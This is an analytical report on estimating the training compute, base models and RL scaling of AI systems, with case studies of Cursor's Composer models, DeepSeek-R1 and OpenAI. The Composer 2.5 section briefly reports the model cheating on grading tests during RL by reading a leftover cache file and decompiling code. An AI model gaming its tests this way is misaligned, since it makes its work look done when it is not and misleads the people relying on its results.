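The EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. Models already on the market have until August 2027. Developers report the amount of text on the official template as one of three ranges. The highest begins at 10 trillion tokens, so Microsoft's 30 trillion would fall into the same range as a collection three times that size. More promisingly, the template calls for the names of any commercially available models that generated synthetic data for the developer. An honest answer would reveal distillation from a competitor, though not how much. Developers must also document their training compute, but they give this information to the EU's AI Office on request and needn't publish it.

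California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources, whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Developers can give the number of data points as a general range. Neither law requires companies to disclose publicly how they grade RL tasks or how much compute RL took. Both laws grew largely out of disputes over copyright and privacy, which concern pre-training text.

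The Foundation Model Transparency Index includes direct questions about compute, but companies can decline to answer. In its 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 out of 100, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14. The totals are a poor guide to openness about training because they also cover topics such as usage policies and a model's effects after release.

### What a product gives away

Users can find clues to a model's origin in its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Developers fix the tokenizer before pre-training, because a model learns a separate internal entry for every token and would have to relearn many of them after a change. Users can tell whether two models cut up the same text differently by comparing how many tokens a company bills for it. If they do, they probably have different base models. A shared tokenizer is much weaker evidence that two models have the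 same base model. Microsoft AI pre-trained MAI-Thinking-1 itself but used an OpenAI tokenizer. OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, also share a tokenizer, but they can't have the same base model because their sizes are so different.

Knowledge cut-off dates, after which a model has seen little or no text, have a similar weakness. Two models with the same date may share a base model, or the developer may have trained separate base models on the same data. A later date doesn't prove a new base model either. In January 2025, OpenAI moved the cut-off of GPT-4o in ChatGPT from late 2023 to June 2024 and kept the name. A developer can move the cut-off by continuing to pre-train an existing model on newer text.

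Output speed gives a hint about size. To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's active parameters from memory, so for a single stream of text

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth / (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

If the chips serving a model can read 16 terabytes per second, a model with 32 billion active parameters at one byte each can generate at most 16,000 / 32 = 500 tokens per second. Someone who measured 100 tokens per second on the same chips could infer that the model has at most 160 billion active parameters, again at one byte each. But outsiders seldom know the bandwidth or the number of bytes per parameter, and developers can exceed this limit. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, trained extra layers for its Composer 2 model that predict several tokens ahead. The main model then checks these predictions together, so it can produce more than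 one token each time it reads its parameters.

Price is a worse guide to size. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Cursor charged $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for Composer 2, and three times as much for a faster version that it described as equally intelligent. For the next model, Composer 2.5, Cursor kept the standard price but raised the fast version to six times that price. Both models have the same base, so an outsider who used the fast price to measure size would have wrongly concluded that the model had doubled in size. Cursor itself compared models by cost per task in the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), because it had no access to the compute behind its rivals' models.

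A model may also give the wrong name for itself. In December 2024, users found that DeepSeek-V3 sometimes claimed to be ChatGPT. DeepSeek may have trained it on ChatGPT's answers, but the model could also have picked up the name from ordinary web pages, which by then were full of those answers. DeepSeek gave the second explanation in its R1 report, where it acknowledged that its web data contained many answers from OpenAI's models and denied adding them intentionally in the final phase of pre-training.

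Access logs are better evidence of distillation, but only the company whose model is being copied can see them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot. Microsoft needed about a million solutions to pass on its own model's skills to a fresh copy, so millions of exchanges could have a real effect. The logs can't show what the developers did with the text or how much it improved their models.

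### Composer 2, an inference that the developer confirmed

Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on another company's model. Within hours, a developer who goes by Fynn had routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy server on his own computer and read the outgoing request, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. The request contained the identifier accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast. Anysphere is the company behind Cursor, Kimi K2.5 is an open model from Moonshot, and 0317 is presumably 17 March, two days before the launch. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and it soon did the same for Composer 2.

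The Decoder credits the discovery to Moonshot employees who examined the model. VentureBeat's version is more specific. In the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user linked to Fynn's post and asked Cursor to confirm or deny the finding. The same user quoted Kimi's licence, which requires products above a certain revenue or number of users to display the model's name.

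The identifier was accurate, although such labels can be left over from earlier experiments. On 20 March, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 had provided the foundation, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces. Moonshot added that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting company. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss".

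Fynn was right about the base model but concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL". Cursor's Lee Robinson replied that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base and the rest went to Cursor's own training, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Before starting RL, Cursor continued pre-training the model on a large dataset of mostly code, a stage not shown in the identifier, and then briefly fine-tuned it on coding tasks.

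Cursor justified the extra pre-training with a side experiment on a smaller Qwen model. It applied three amounts of continued pre-training, then gave each version an identical RL run. The better a version predicted code before RL, the higher its reward afterwards. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, concludes that better base knowledge reliably produces a better agent. "Reliably" is a strong word for a result from only three versions of one small model, but the experiment does show why outsiders are wrong to credit RL with all the progress made after the base model.

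The RL stage resembles the open recipes, with one difference that matters for reliability. Cursor subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because dividing greatly magnifies trivial differences when every attempt is equally correct. However, dividing also magnifies rare failures. Without it, a single failure in a group of 16 has an advantage of −0.94 instead of −3.87, or about a quarter of the weight.

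The gain from this training varied by test. It was largest on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work and which is the closest of the three tests to the tasks Cursor trained for. The score there rose from 36.0% for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3% for Composer 2. On Terminal-Bench it rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's harness, but Moonshot reported 73.0%, so Composer 2's 73.7% is a gain of either 8.6 or 0.7 percentage points.

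Cursor named the base of its next model, Composer 2.5, from the start. *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85% of the compute to Cursor's own additional training and RL. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, a post on a minor technology blog, reads the accompanying chart as showing 7.5% each for Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. An equal split fits Moonshot's own figures. Moonshot trained K2 on about 15.5 trillion tokens and continued on about 15 trillion more to make K2.5, so the two stages should have used nearly the same amount of compute.

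Outsiders can use those token counts to convert Cursor's percentages into rough amounts of compute. With 32 billion active parameters, the 6-FLOP rule gives 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3.05 × 10¹³), or about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for the base model.

| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's share of compute | about 25% | 15% |
| Cursor's share | about 75% | 85% |
| Cursor's training relative to the base | 3 times | 5.7 times |
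| Cursor's training, estimated | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The estimates assume that Cursor counted compute in FLOP, in the same way for both models. Outsiders can't calculate even this much for any recent model from OpenAI or Anthropic. On these figures, Cursor's training for Composer 2 took nearly three times the compute of MAI-Thinking-1's main pre-training phase. The amount of RL remains unknown because Cursor published no split between RL and continued pre-training. Secondary reports add to the confusion. The Decoder changed Robinson's quarter of the compute to a quarter of the pre-training, and VentureBeat wrote of a "4x scale-up" in compute without saying relative to what. That could be Robinson's quarter inverted.

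Composer 2.5 used the same base model but raised the Terminal-Bench score from 61.7% to 69.3% and the SWE-bench Multilingual score from 73.7% to 79.8%. It eliminated about a fifth of the failures on the first test and slightly more than a fifth on the second. The extra compute can't explain the whole improvement, because Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks and a new training method.

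Cursor's reasons for both changes support the arithmetic of group comparison. During RL, the model began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones as the run went on. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the program's tests grade the result. The model again found ways to cheat, once by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file and once by decompiling code to reconstruct what it needed.

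The new method deals with small mistakes inside long attempts. A model might call a tool that doesn't exist, get an error message and still finish the job, in which case the final reward barely reflects the mistake. Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's next-token probabilities. It then trains the model to produce the changed probabilities without the hint. The model can then learn from a mistake even when the whole attempt succeeds. Cursor describes using the method for things like coding style and communication, but hasn't published how it affects how often the model succeeds when it repeats the same task.

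Cursor's next model will be harder to analyse because it will not be built on an open base model, the one known quantity that makes the estimates in the table possible. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that the company is training it from scratch, with ten to twenty times the compute of earlier Cursor models.

### Did OpenAI reuse GPT-4o's base model?

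Kourabi and Patel similarly claim that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use the base model of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that post-training and larger RL runs alone drove 18 months of progress. If this is true, the sequence from o1 to GPT-5 is one of the best natural experiments on scaling RL, because the base model stayed the same while RL grew. But they state it as fact without citing a document, a measurement or a named person, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

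The product traces only partly fit the claim. All these models use the same tokenizer, which is weak evidence, for the reasons above. But OpenAI gives them different cut-off dates: October 2023 for o1, June 2024 for o3, September 2024 for GPT-5 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2, the newest of the series when Kourabi and Patel wrote. A base model left untouched after GPT-4o's release in May 2024 couldn't have been trained on text from 2025, so OpenAI either trained a new base model at some point or continued pre-training the old one. Kourabi and Patel themselves describe OpenAI feeding data from its various projects back into "mid-training", a stage between pre-training and RL.

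The second possibility would be consistent with the claim about the base model but would undermine the conclusion that post-training produced all of the improvement. Composer 2's developer confirmed that it used an old base model, but also spent an unknown part of the remaining compute on more pre-training. This makes the claim about OpenAI more plausible, because it shows that a company can get a much stronger coding model out of an existing base. It also shows that a model described as having the "same base model" may have had further pre-training.

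A trace like Cursor's is unlikely to settle the question. Fynn could read the internal model name because Cursor's software sent it from the user's own computer, but OpenAI's customers send only the product name.

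## Estimating training compute from hardware and company accounts

Outsiders can estimate training compute in two ways. One starts from the model and multiplies 6 FLOP by the active parameters and the training tokens. The other starts from the hardware:

FLOP = chips × hours × 3600 × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip can perform in theory, and utilisation is the share of that speed the job achieves.

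Both methods can be applied to DeepSeek-V3, whose base model DeepSeek also used for R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training on Nvidia H800s. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so the first method gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* (2025) divides this by the number of operations the chips could have done in that time, at 1.5 × 10¹⁵ per second per chip, and gets a utilisation of about 23%.

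Rearranging the hardware route and adding a price gives the cost of a run:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3600) × price per GPU-hour

If training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on GPUs with a peak speed of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 23% utilization, it used 3.3 × 10²⁴ / (1.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.23 × 3600), or about 2.65 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost $5.3 million. DeepSeek's figures leave out earlier research and experiments.

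The peak speed and the utilisation used in an estimate must be based on the same number format. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly with 8-bit numbers, for which Epoch AI takes the H800's peak to be 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The chip's peak for 16-bit numbers is 9.89 × 10¹⁴, and the run's utilisation was 35% of that peak. Combining the 35% with the 8-bit peak would overestimate the compute by about half.

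Utilisation is usually the weakest input, especially for RL. Most of the work in RL is generating text, during which chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training and fine-tuning. For RL they give 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. The table applies their equation to a job of 10²⁴ FLOP on H800s, using the chip's 16-bit peak throughput and a price of $2 per chip-hour.

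| Utilisation | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.8 million | $1.6 million |
| 20% | 1.4 million | $2.8 million |
| 5% | 5.6 million | $11 million |
| 1% | 28 million | $56 million |

An outsider who knows exactly how much a laboratory spent on RL could still misestimate the FLOP used by a factor of ten or more.

### Checking the method on DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 without saying how much compute its RL had used. Epoch AI estimated it soon afterwards. Its calculation covered R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek trained by RL alone, and went as follows:

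8,000 updates × 1,024 problems × 64 attempts × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion parameters × 8 FLOP ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

The last factor is 8 instead of 6 because DeepSeek's attention mechanism makes generating long texts unusually compute-intensive. Epoch AI read the number of updates and the average length from DeepSeek's charts. It had to take the number of problems and attempts from an earlier DeepSeek paper, and it named these figures as the largest uncertainty. At V3's utilisation, the job would have cost about $1 million, or about 20% of the cost of pre-training.

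DeepSeek published the real figures in September 2025, in the peer-reviewed version of its report, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The article gives the settings of the run, and its supplement reports that the run used 512 H800s for about 198 hours.

| R1-Zero | Epoch AI's estimate | DeepSeek's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 8,000 | 10,400 |
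| Attempts per update | 65,536 | 512 |
| Attempts in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| H800-hours | about 490,000 | 101,000 |
| Cost at $2 an hour | about $1 million | $202,000 |
| Share of pre-training | about 20% | 3.8% |

The estimate was therefore about five times too high in both chip-hours and dollars. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts RL compute at 3.75% of pre-training compute, using a rounded 100,000 chip-hours. This is a ratio of chip-hours, but the share of FLOP is probably smaller because RL uses chips less efficiently.

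If R1-Zero's training used 5% to 20% of the GPUs' peak 8-bit throughput, its GPU-hours convert to between 2.7 × 10²² and 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.8% to 3.3% of the compute used to pre-train V3. By this measure, Epoch AI's estimate was between 6 and 22 times too high.

The estimate may be even further off than that. If Epoch AI was right about the average length of an attempt, 5.3 million attempts contain about 21 billion tokens, and its formula gives only 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a hundredth of its estimate. Utilisation over the 101,000 chip-hours would then have been about 1%. If attempts averaged 8,000 tokens, it would have been about 2% or slightly more. Denain and Wu's appendix therefore seems closer to the truth than their main text, at least for this run.

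The dollar estimate was more accurate than the FLOP estimate because two errors partly cancelled. Epoch AI overestimated the number of attempts by a factor of about 100, but it also overestimated the chips' efficiency by a factor of about 20. It had considered a utilisation of around 5% in RL but dismissed it as unrealistically low.

DeepSeek's description of its software suggests why utilisation was so low. The software generates attempts, scores them and then updates the model, unloading each component from the chips' memory before the next one starts. DeepSeek ran 650 of these rounds, each with 8,192 attempts and averaging about 18 minutes. Epoch AI puts R1's speed when serving customers at 50 tokens per second. At that speed, an attempt of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes, so many chips may have had little to do while the longest attempts finished. Microsoft's software overlaps these steps,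 so its utilisation was probably higher.

DeepSeek's accounts list R1 separately, at 41,000 H800-hours plus 5,000 to create the fine-tuning data. Including R1-Zero, the whole project from V3's base model onwards used 147,000 hours and cost $294,000. Epoch AI's guess for the whole project was also about $1 million, which was 3.4 times too high. Most of the $294,000 went to R1-Zero, and the sum excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model and the base model, which cost about 18 times as much. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* nevertheless attributes the full sum to R1 and compares it with the much larger figures for American models.

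Few other developers have published how many GPU-hours an RL stage took. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the RL stage of M1, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, as using 512 H800s for three weeks, or 258,000 GPU-hours, at a cost of $530,000. Nvidia reported 140,000 hours on the similar H100 chip for the RL stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Epoch AI converted this to about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP by assuming 30% utilisation, but utilisation of 5% to 20% would give 2.5 × 10²² to 10²³ FLOP. The guide also lists OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at 2.1 million H100-hours, but OpenAI did not publish how these were split between pre-training and RL, so outsiders can infer little about either stage from the total.

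These models all have published weights. For a closed model, outsiders usually don't know how many parameters, tokens, attempts or chip-hours were involved, so they have to start from the company's spending.

### Final training runs in the company accounts

A company's spending on compute covers much more than training its released models. It also pays for serving customers, running experiments, generating synthetic data and training models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu estimated what share of R&D compute spending went to final training runs at three companies.

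| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute spending | about $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Source of spending | media reports | share-offering documents | share-offering documents |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released about a quarter later, since a developer pays for the work before the release. They estimated each model's FLOP, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted it to dollars with the cost equation, at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. To get error bars, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, price and any missing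 FLOP counts.

The results are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu call this a lower bound because they removed Hailuo from the final runs but not from the R&D total. Z.ai's total includes computing it bought from outside suppliers but not its own hardware, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

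The OpenAI figure has a different weakness, as it depends partly on an assumption about amortization. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that the $5 billion includes a reported $3 billion for training models. The other $2 billion is double the reported $1 billion for "research compute amortization", because Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spreads the cost of this hardware over two years.

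The shares also measure spending. The final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP, because experiments involve more failed jobs, debugging and waiting, and so tend to use chips less efficiently than a large final run.

Still, all three companies spent most of their R&D compute on something other than final runs, despite differing greatly in size. Followers might spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what worked for the leaders and skip some experiments. MiniMax's share fits this but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu rightly draw no conclusion from three companies.

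The shares may not hold for the leading laboratories today. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. If OpenAI's 2024 share of 9.6% also applied to its projected $9 billion of R&D compute in 2025, its final runs would have cost about $860 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, that buys about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a pre-training utilisation of 30%, but only 1.5 × 10²⁶ at 10%, a plausible figure for RL. Either amount would have to cover every model OpenAI released that year.

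### The 2026 share offerings

Denain and Wu hoped that share offerings by OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, would bring better data. Anthropic confidentially filed a draft prospectus on 1 June 2026 (Garfinkle, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, 2026). No public version had appeared by 6 September, according to AllMind's market commentary *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

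SpaceX filed publicly on 20 May. Anthropic will pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, according to CNBC's reading of the filing, as relayed by the news site Your AI Reference in *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts chips by their speed relative to an H100.

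These two numbers can be used to check the price in the cost equation. Colossus 1 provides about 219 million H100-equivalent hours a month, so Anthropic would pay about $5.70 for each. An outsider who knew only the monthly bill and assumed $2 an hour would have inferred 625 million hours, nearly three times too many. The true price may be lower, because the deal also includes part of a second data centre, Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI also suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium. It reports that GPU-hour prices in general rose by about 30% in 2026, so estimates that divide this year's spending by last year's prices will overstate compute.

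Denain and Wu could work out what MiniMax and Z.ai spent on final training runs because both companies publish most of their models, along with their sizes and often their token counts. The Hong Kong documents gave only total R&D spending. A prospectus from Anthropic or OpenAI could give the same total, but without similar details about the models, outsiders might still be unable to calculate how much of it went to final runs.

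### GPT-5 and its successor

Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 (August 2025) with less compute than GPT-4.5, a large model from earlier that year. This would break OpenAI's pattern of raising training compute about a hundredfold with each generation of GPT.

Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by cutting pre-training to $20 million and keeping post-training at $2 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough because it rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

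According to Epoch AI, OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new reinforcement learning (RL) methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. RL on a larger model needs more experiments, each of which takes longer, and suitable training tasks were scarce. Anthropic's lead in coding added to the time pressure. Including experiments, OpenAI may well have spent more on developing GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5.

The share of GPT-5's training compute used for RL is far less certain. Epoch AI estimates that RL used anywhere from 10% to 200% as much compute as pre-training. At the high end, RL would be two-thirds of the total. The total could be anywhere from 1.1 to 3 times the pre-training compute, so even someone who knew GPT-5's size and token count exactly could be wrong about the total by a factor of almost three.

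Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI's next flagship would use more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI later described GPT-6 Astra's training run as its largest so far, which supports the prediction, but the amount of compute is very uncertain. If the run's 100,000 or more GPUs were H100s that ran for one month at 10% utilisation, they performed 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If they were newer Blackwell chips, which are about 2.5 times as fast, and ran for three months at 30%, they performed 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Both sets of assumptions are reasonable, but the resulting estimates differ by a factor of more than 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI acknowledged that it had only limited data on the training compute of closed models released since early 2025.

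### When RL catches up with total compute

In 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI argued that the rapid growth of RL compute would soon have to end. OpenAI had increased it about tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. Total compute for the largest training runs was growing only about fourfold a year. If RL compute started far below this total but kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would soon reach the total and could then grow no faster than the total did.

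The time this takes depends on the initial gap. If the total is G times as large as RL compute, and RL grows tenfold every m months, they meet after

t = log₁₀(G) / (1/m − log₁₀(4)/12) months

The table counts from April 2025, when OpenAI released o3.

| RL grows tenfold every | Gap of 100 | Gap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 months (November 2025) | 11 months (March 2026) |
| 4 months | 10 months (February 2026) | 15 months (July 2026) |
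| 5 months | 13 months (May 2026) | 20 months (December 2026) |

The estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1, on which You partly based his sense of the gap, was much too high. Each further factor of ten in the gap delays its closing by only about three and a half to seven months, so an error of 6 to 22 times moves the date by three to nine months.

The growth rate matters much more, and it comes from a single pair of models. If RL compute grew tenfold a year, it would take five years to close a hundredfold gap. RL could stall earlier for lack of suitable problems, or better data and algorithms could keep improving the models after compute growth slows.

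Given the available hardware, RL compute can't have kept growing at its early pace for long. Tenfold growth every four months from April 2025 to October 2026 would multiply it by about 32,000. If o3's RL took 10²⁴ FLOP, a run today would need 3 × 10²⁸. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, for all purposes including serving ChatGPT. At 10% utilisation, all of those chips together would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, a sixth of what the run would need. OpenAI has added chips since then, and o3's RL may have used less compute, but neither is likely to have allowed the early pace to continue. Growth must have slowed, either because RL reached the limit set by total compute or because something else, such as a shortage of good tasks, slowed it first.

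It is harder to establish whether RL compute caught up with pre-training in 2026. xAI's statement about Grok 4 and Cursor's compute split for Composer 2.5 suggest that some companies have reached parity, while Kourabi and Patel's claim about Google suggests that others haven't. None of the three includes a measured amount of RL. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published a ratio of RL to pre-training compute. "Parity" is also ambiguous, because two stages with equal chip-hours could differ tenfold in FLOP if RL runs at 3% utilisation and pre-training at 30%.

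A company that reuses a base model can also keep adding RL until it has used several times as much compute on it as on pre-training. But it can't keep increasing RL compute faster than it adds chips or takes them from other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, and it expects roughly the same growth for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 20 months, compared with the four months between o1 and o3.

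Even fourfold annual growth depends on the two companies taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI thinks they together had 15% to 20% at the end of 2025, when the world's total was growing about threefold a year. If both rates continued, a 20% share would become about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the total, and at threefold a year each tenfold increase would take just over two years.

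## Controlled experiments on scaling reinforcement learning

If RL compute can grow only three- or fourfold a year, it matters a lot how much each increase improves a model. The laboratories' own runs are a poor guide, because developers change base models, output limits and tasks along the way. Several research groups have run experiments that hold most of these factors fixed and vary one at a time. Their runs are far smaller than the leading laboratories', but the groups publish their settings and results.

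### A curve with a ceiling

The largest of these studies, by Khatri and colleagues, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. The researchers, most of whom did the work at Meta, mostly used a model with 8 billion parameters, but ran some experiments on Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters. They trained on about 53,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers, and in one experiment they added programming problems. Every 100 training steps, they had the model attempt 1,000 held-out mathematics problems 16 times each, and they plotted the average success rate against RL compute.

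They describe the results with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

- C is the RL compute so far, in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the success rate at that point.
- R0 is the success rate before RL.
- A is the ceiling, which the success rate approaches as compute grows without limit.
- Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. (When C equals Cmid, the denominator is 2.)
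- B is the steepness. With a larger B, more of the gain comes close to Cmid.

The ceiling applies to one combination of model, data and recipe, not to RL in general. It is also an average over problems, so it doesn't show how reliably the model solves any particular one. A ceiling of 0.6 could mean that the model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, or that it solves every problem 60% of the time.

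### Why early data may not reveal the ceiling

Suppose two curves both have R0 = 0.2 and B = 1. One has a low ceiling that it approaches quickly (A = 0.6, Cmid = 1), and the other has a high ceiling that it approaches more slowly (A = 1.0, Cmid = 3). At C = 1, the low-ceiling curve gives 0.2 + 0.4/(1 + 1) = 0.40 and the high-ceiling curve gives 0.2 + 0.8/(1 + 3) = 0.40.

| Compute C | Low ceiling (A = 0.6, Cmid = 1) | High ceiling (A = 1.0, Cmid = 3) |
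|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

Up to C = 1, the curves are never more than about 0.02 apart, so a developer who stopped there would struggle to tell whether a hundred times the compute would bring the model to 60% or to 98%. The curves stay close because the early gain is roughly (A − R0) × (C / Cmid)^B, so a higher ceiling A and a larger Cmid largely cancel out. They separate only once one of them starts to bend.

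In real runs, a smaller batch also looked better at first and fell behind later. With 768 attempts per update, the 8-billion-parameter model reached half its gain after about 2,500 GPU-hours, and its fitted ceiling was 0.610. With 2,048 attempts per update, it took about 10,900 GPU-hours to reach half its gain, but its fitted ceiling was 0.645. Raising the output limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 had almost the same effect as enlarging the batch.

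The choice of formula can matter even more than the amount of data. Researchers usually describe pre-training with a power law, which in this setting would be R = A − D / C^B, where D is a constant. Khatri and colleagues fitted both formulas to the same stretch of their longest run, from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours. The power law gave a ceiling of 1.0 and the sigmoid gave 0.645. When they left out the data before 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74 and the sigmoid's stayed the same. The run flattened near 0.65, so the sigmoid was right in this case. But the sigmoid fit only tried ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, so it could not have returned 1.0. That limit didn't determine the result here, since 0.645 is well inside the range, but it would matter for a model with a true ceiling of 0.95.

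### The 100,000 GPU-hour prediction

In the study's best-known result, the researchers fitted the sigmoid to a run's measurements up to 50,000 GPU-hours, extended the curve to 100,000 and let the run continue. The later measurements closely followed the predicted curve. The full run used about as many chip-hours as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, but on much faster chips.

This was an easier test than it sounds. By the published values for this run (A = 0.645, B = 1.70, Cmid = 10,909), the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000, so the predicted rise in the second half was at most about three percentage points. For Scout, the researchers fitted the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. By the same calculation, the model went from 90% of its gain to 98% over that range.

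The prediction shows that a good recipe can run for a long time without collapsing, which many recipes can't. In the same study, a version of DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more attempts hit the length limit. The prediction also shows that a curve that has started to flatten tends to keep flattening. But it's weak evidence that anyone can find the ceiling from the steep part of the curve, which a laboratory would need to do before committing to a run a hundred times larger.

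Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that such predictions don't always work. They fitted both sigmoid curves and straight lines on a logarithmic axis, and how well the fits predicted later training varied with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

### What raised the ceiling and what only changed the speed

Khatri and colleagues also tested the parts of the recipe one by one. The table lists the changes that most clearly affected the ceiling.

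| Change | Fitted ceiling before | Fitted ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Larger batches (768 to 2,048 attempts) | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Longer outputs (about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens) | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (8 billion parameters to Scout) | 0.610 | 0.710 |

The 32-bit numbers help because they reduce the mismatch in token probabilities between the generating and training chips, a problem Microsoft also had to deal with. Replacing the formula that limits each update also raised the performance ceiling. Other choices, such as how to average over tokens, scale the advantages and discourage long outputs, mostly changed how fast the model approached that ceiling.

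The division between choices that affect the ceiling and choices that mainly affect speed is less clear than the study's abstract suggests. The abstract puts problem selection in the second group, yet in one experiment the researchers raised the ceiling by permanently removing every problem that the model had learned to solve at least 90% of the time. A part's effect on the ceiling also depends on the rest of the recipe. When the researchers took single parts out of the finished recipe, nearly all the variants ended up within 0.02 of each other, which is the study's margin of error. The 32-bit numbers made a big difference to the basic recipe, almost none to the finished recipe on the small model, and some on Scout.

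Like Microsoft's filter, the 90% rule removes problems from training while the model still sometimes fails them. The study reports only average success rates, so it's unclear whether the number of problems the model solves 99% of the time went up or down.

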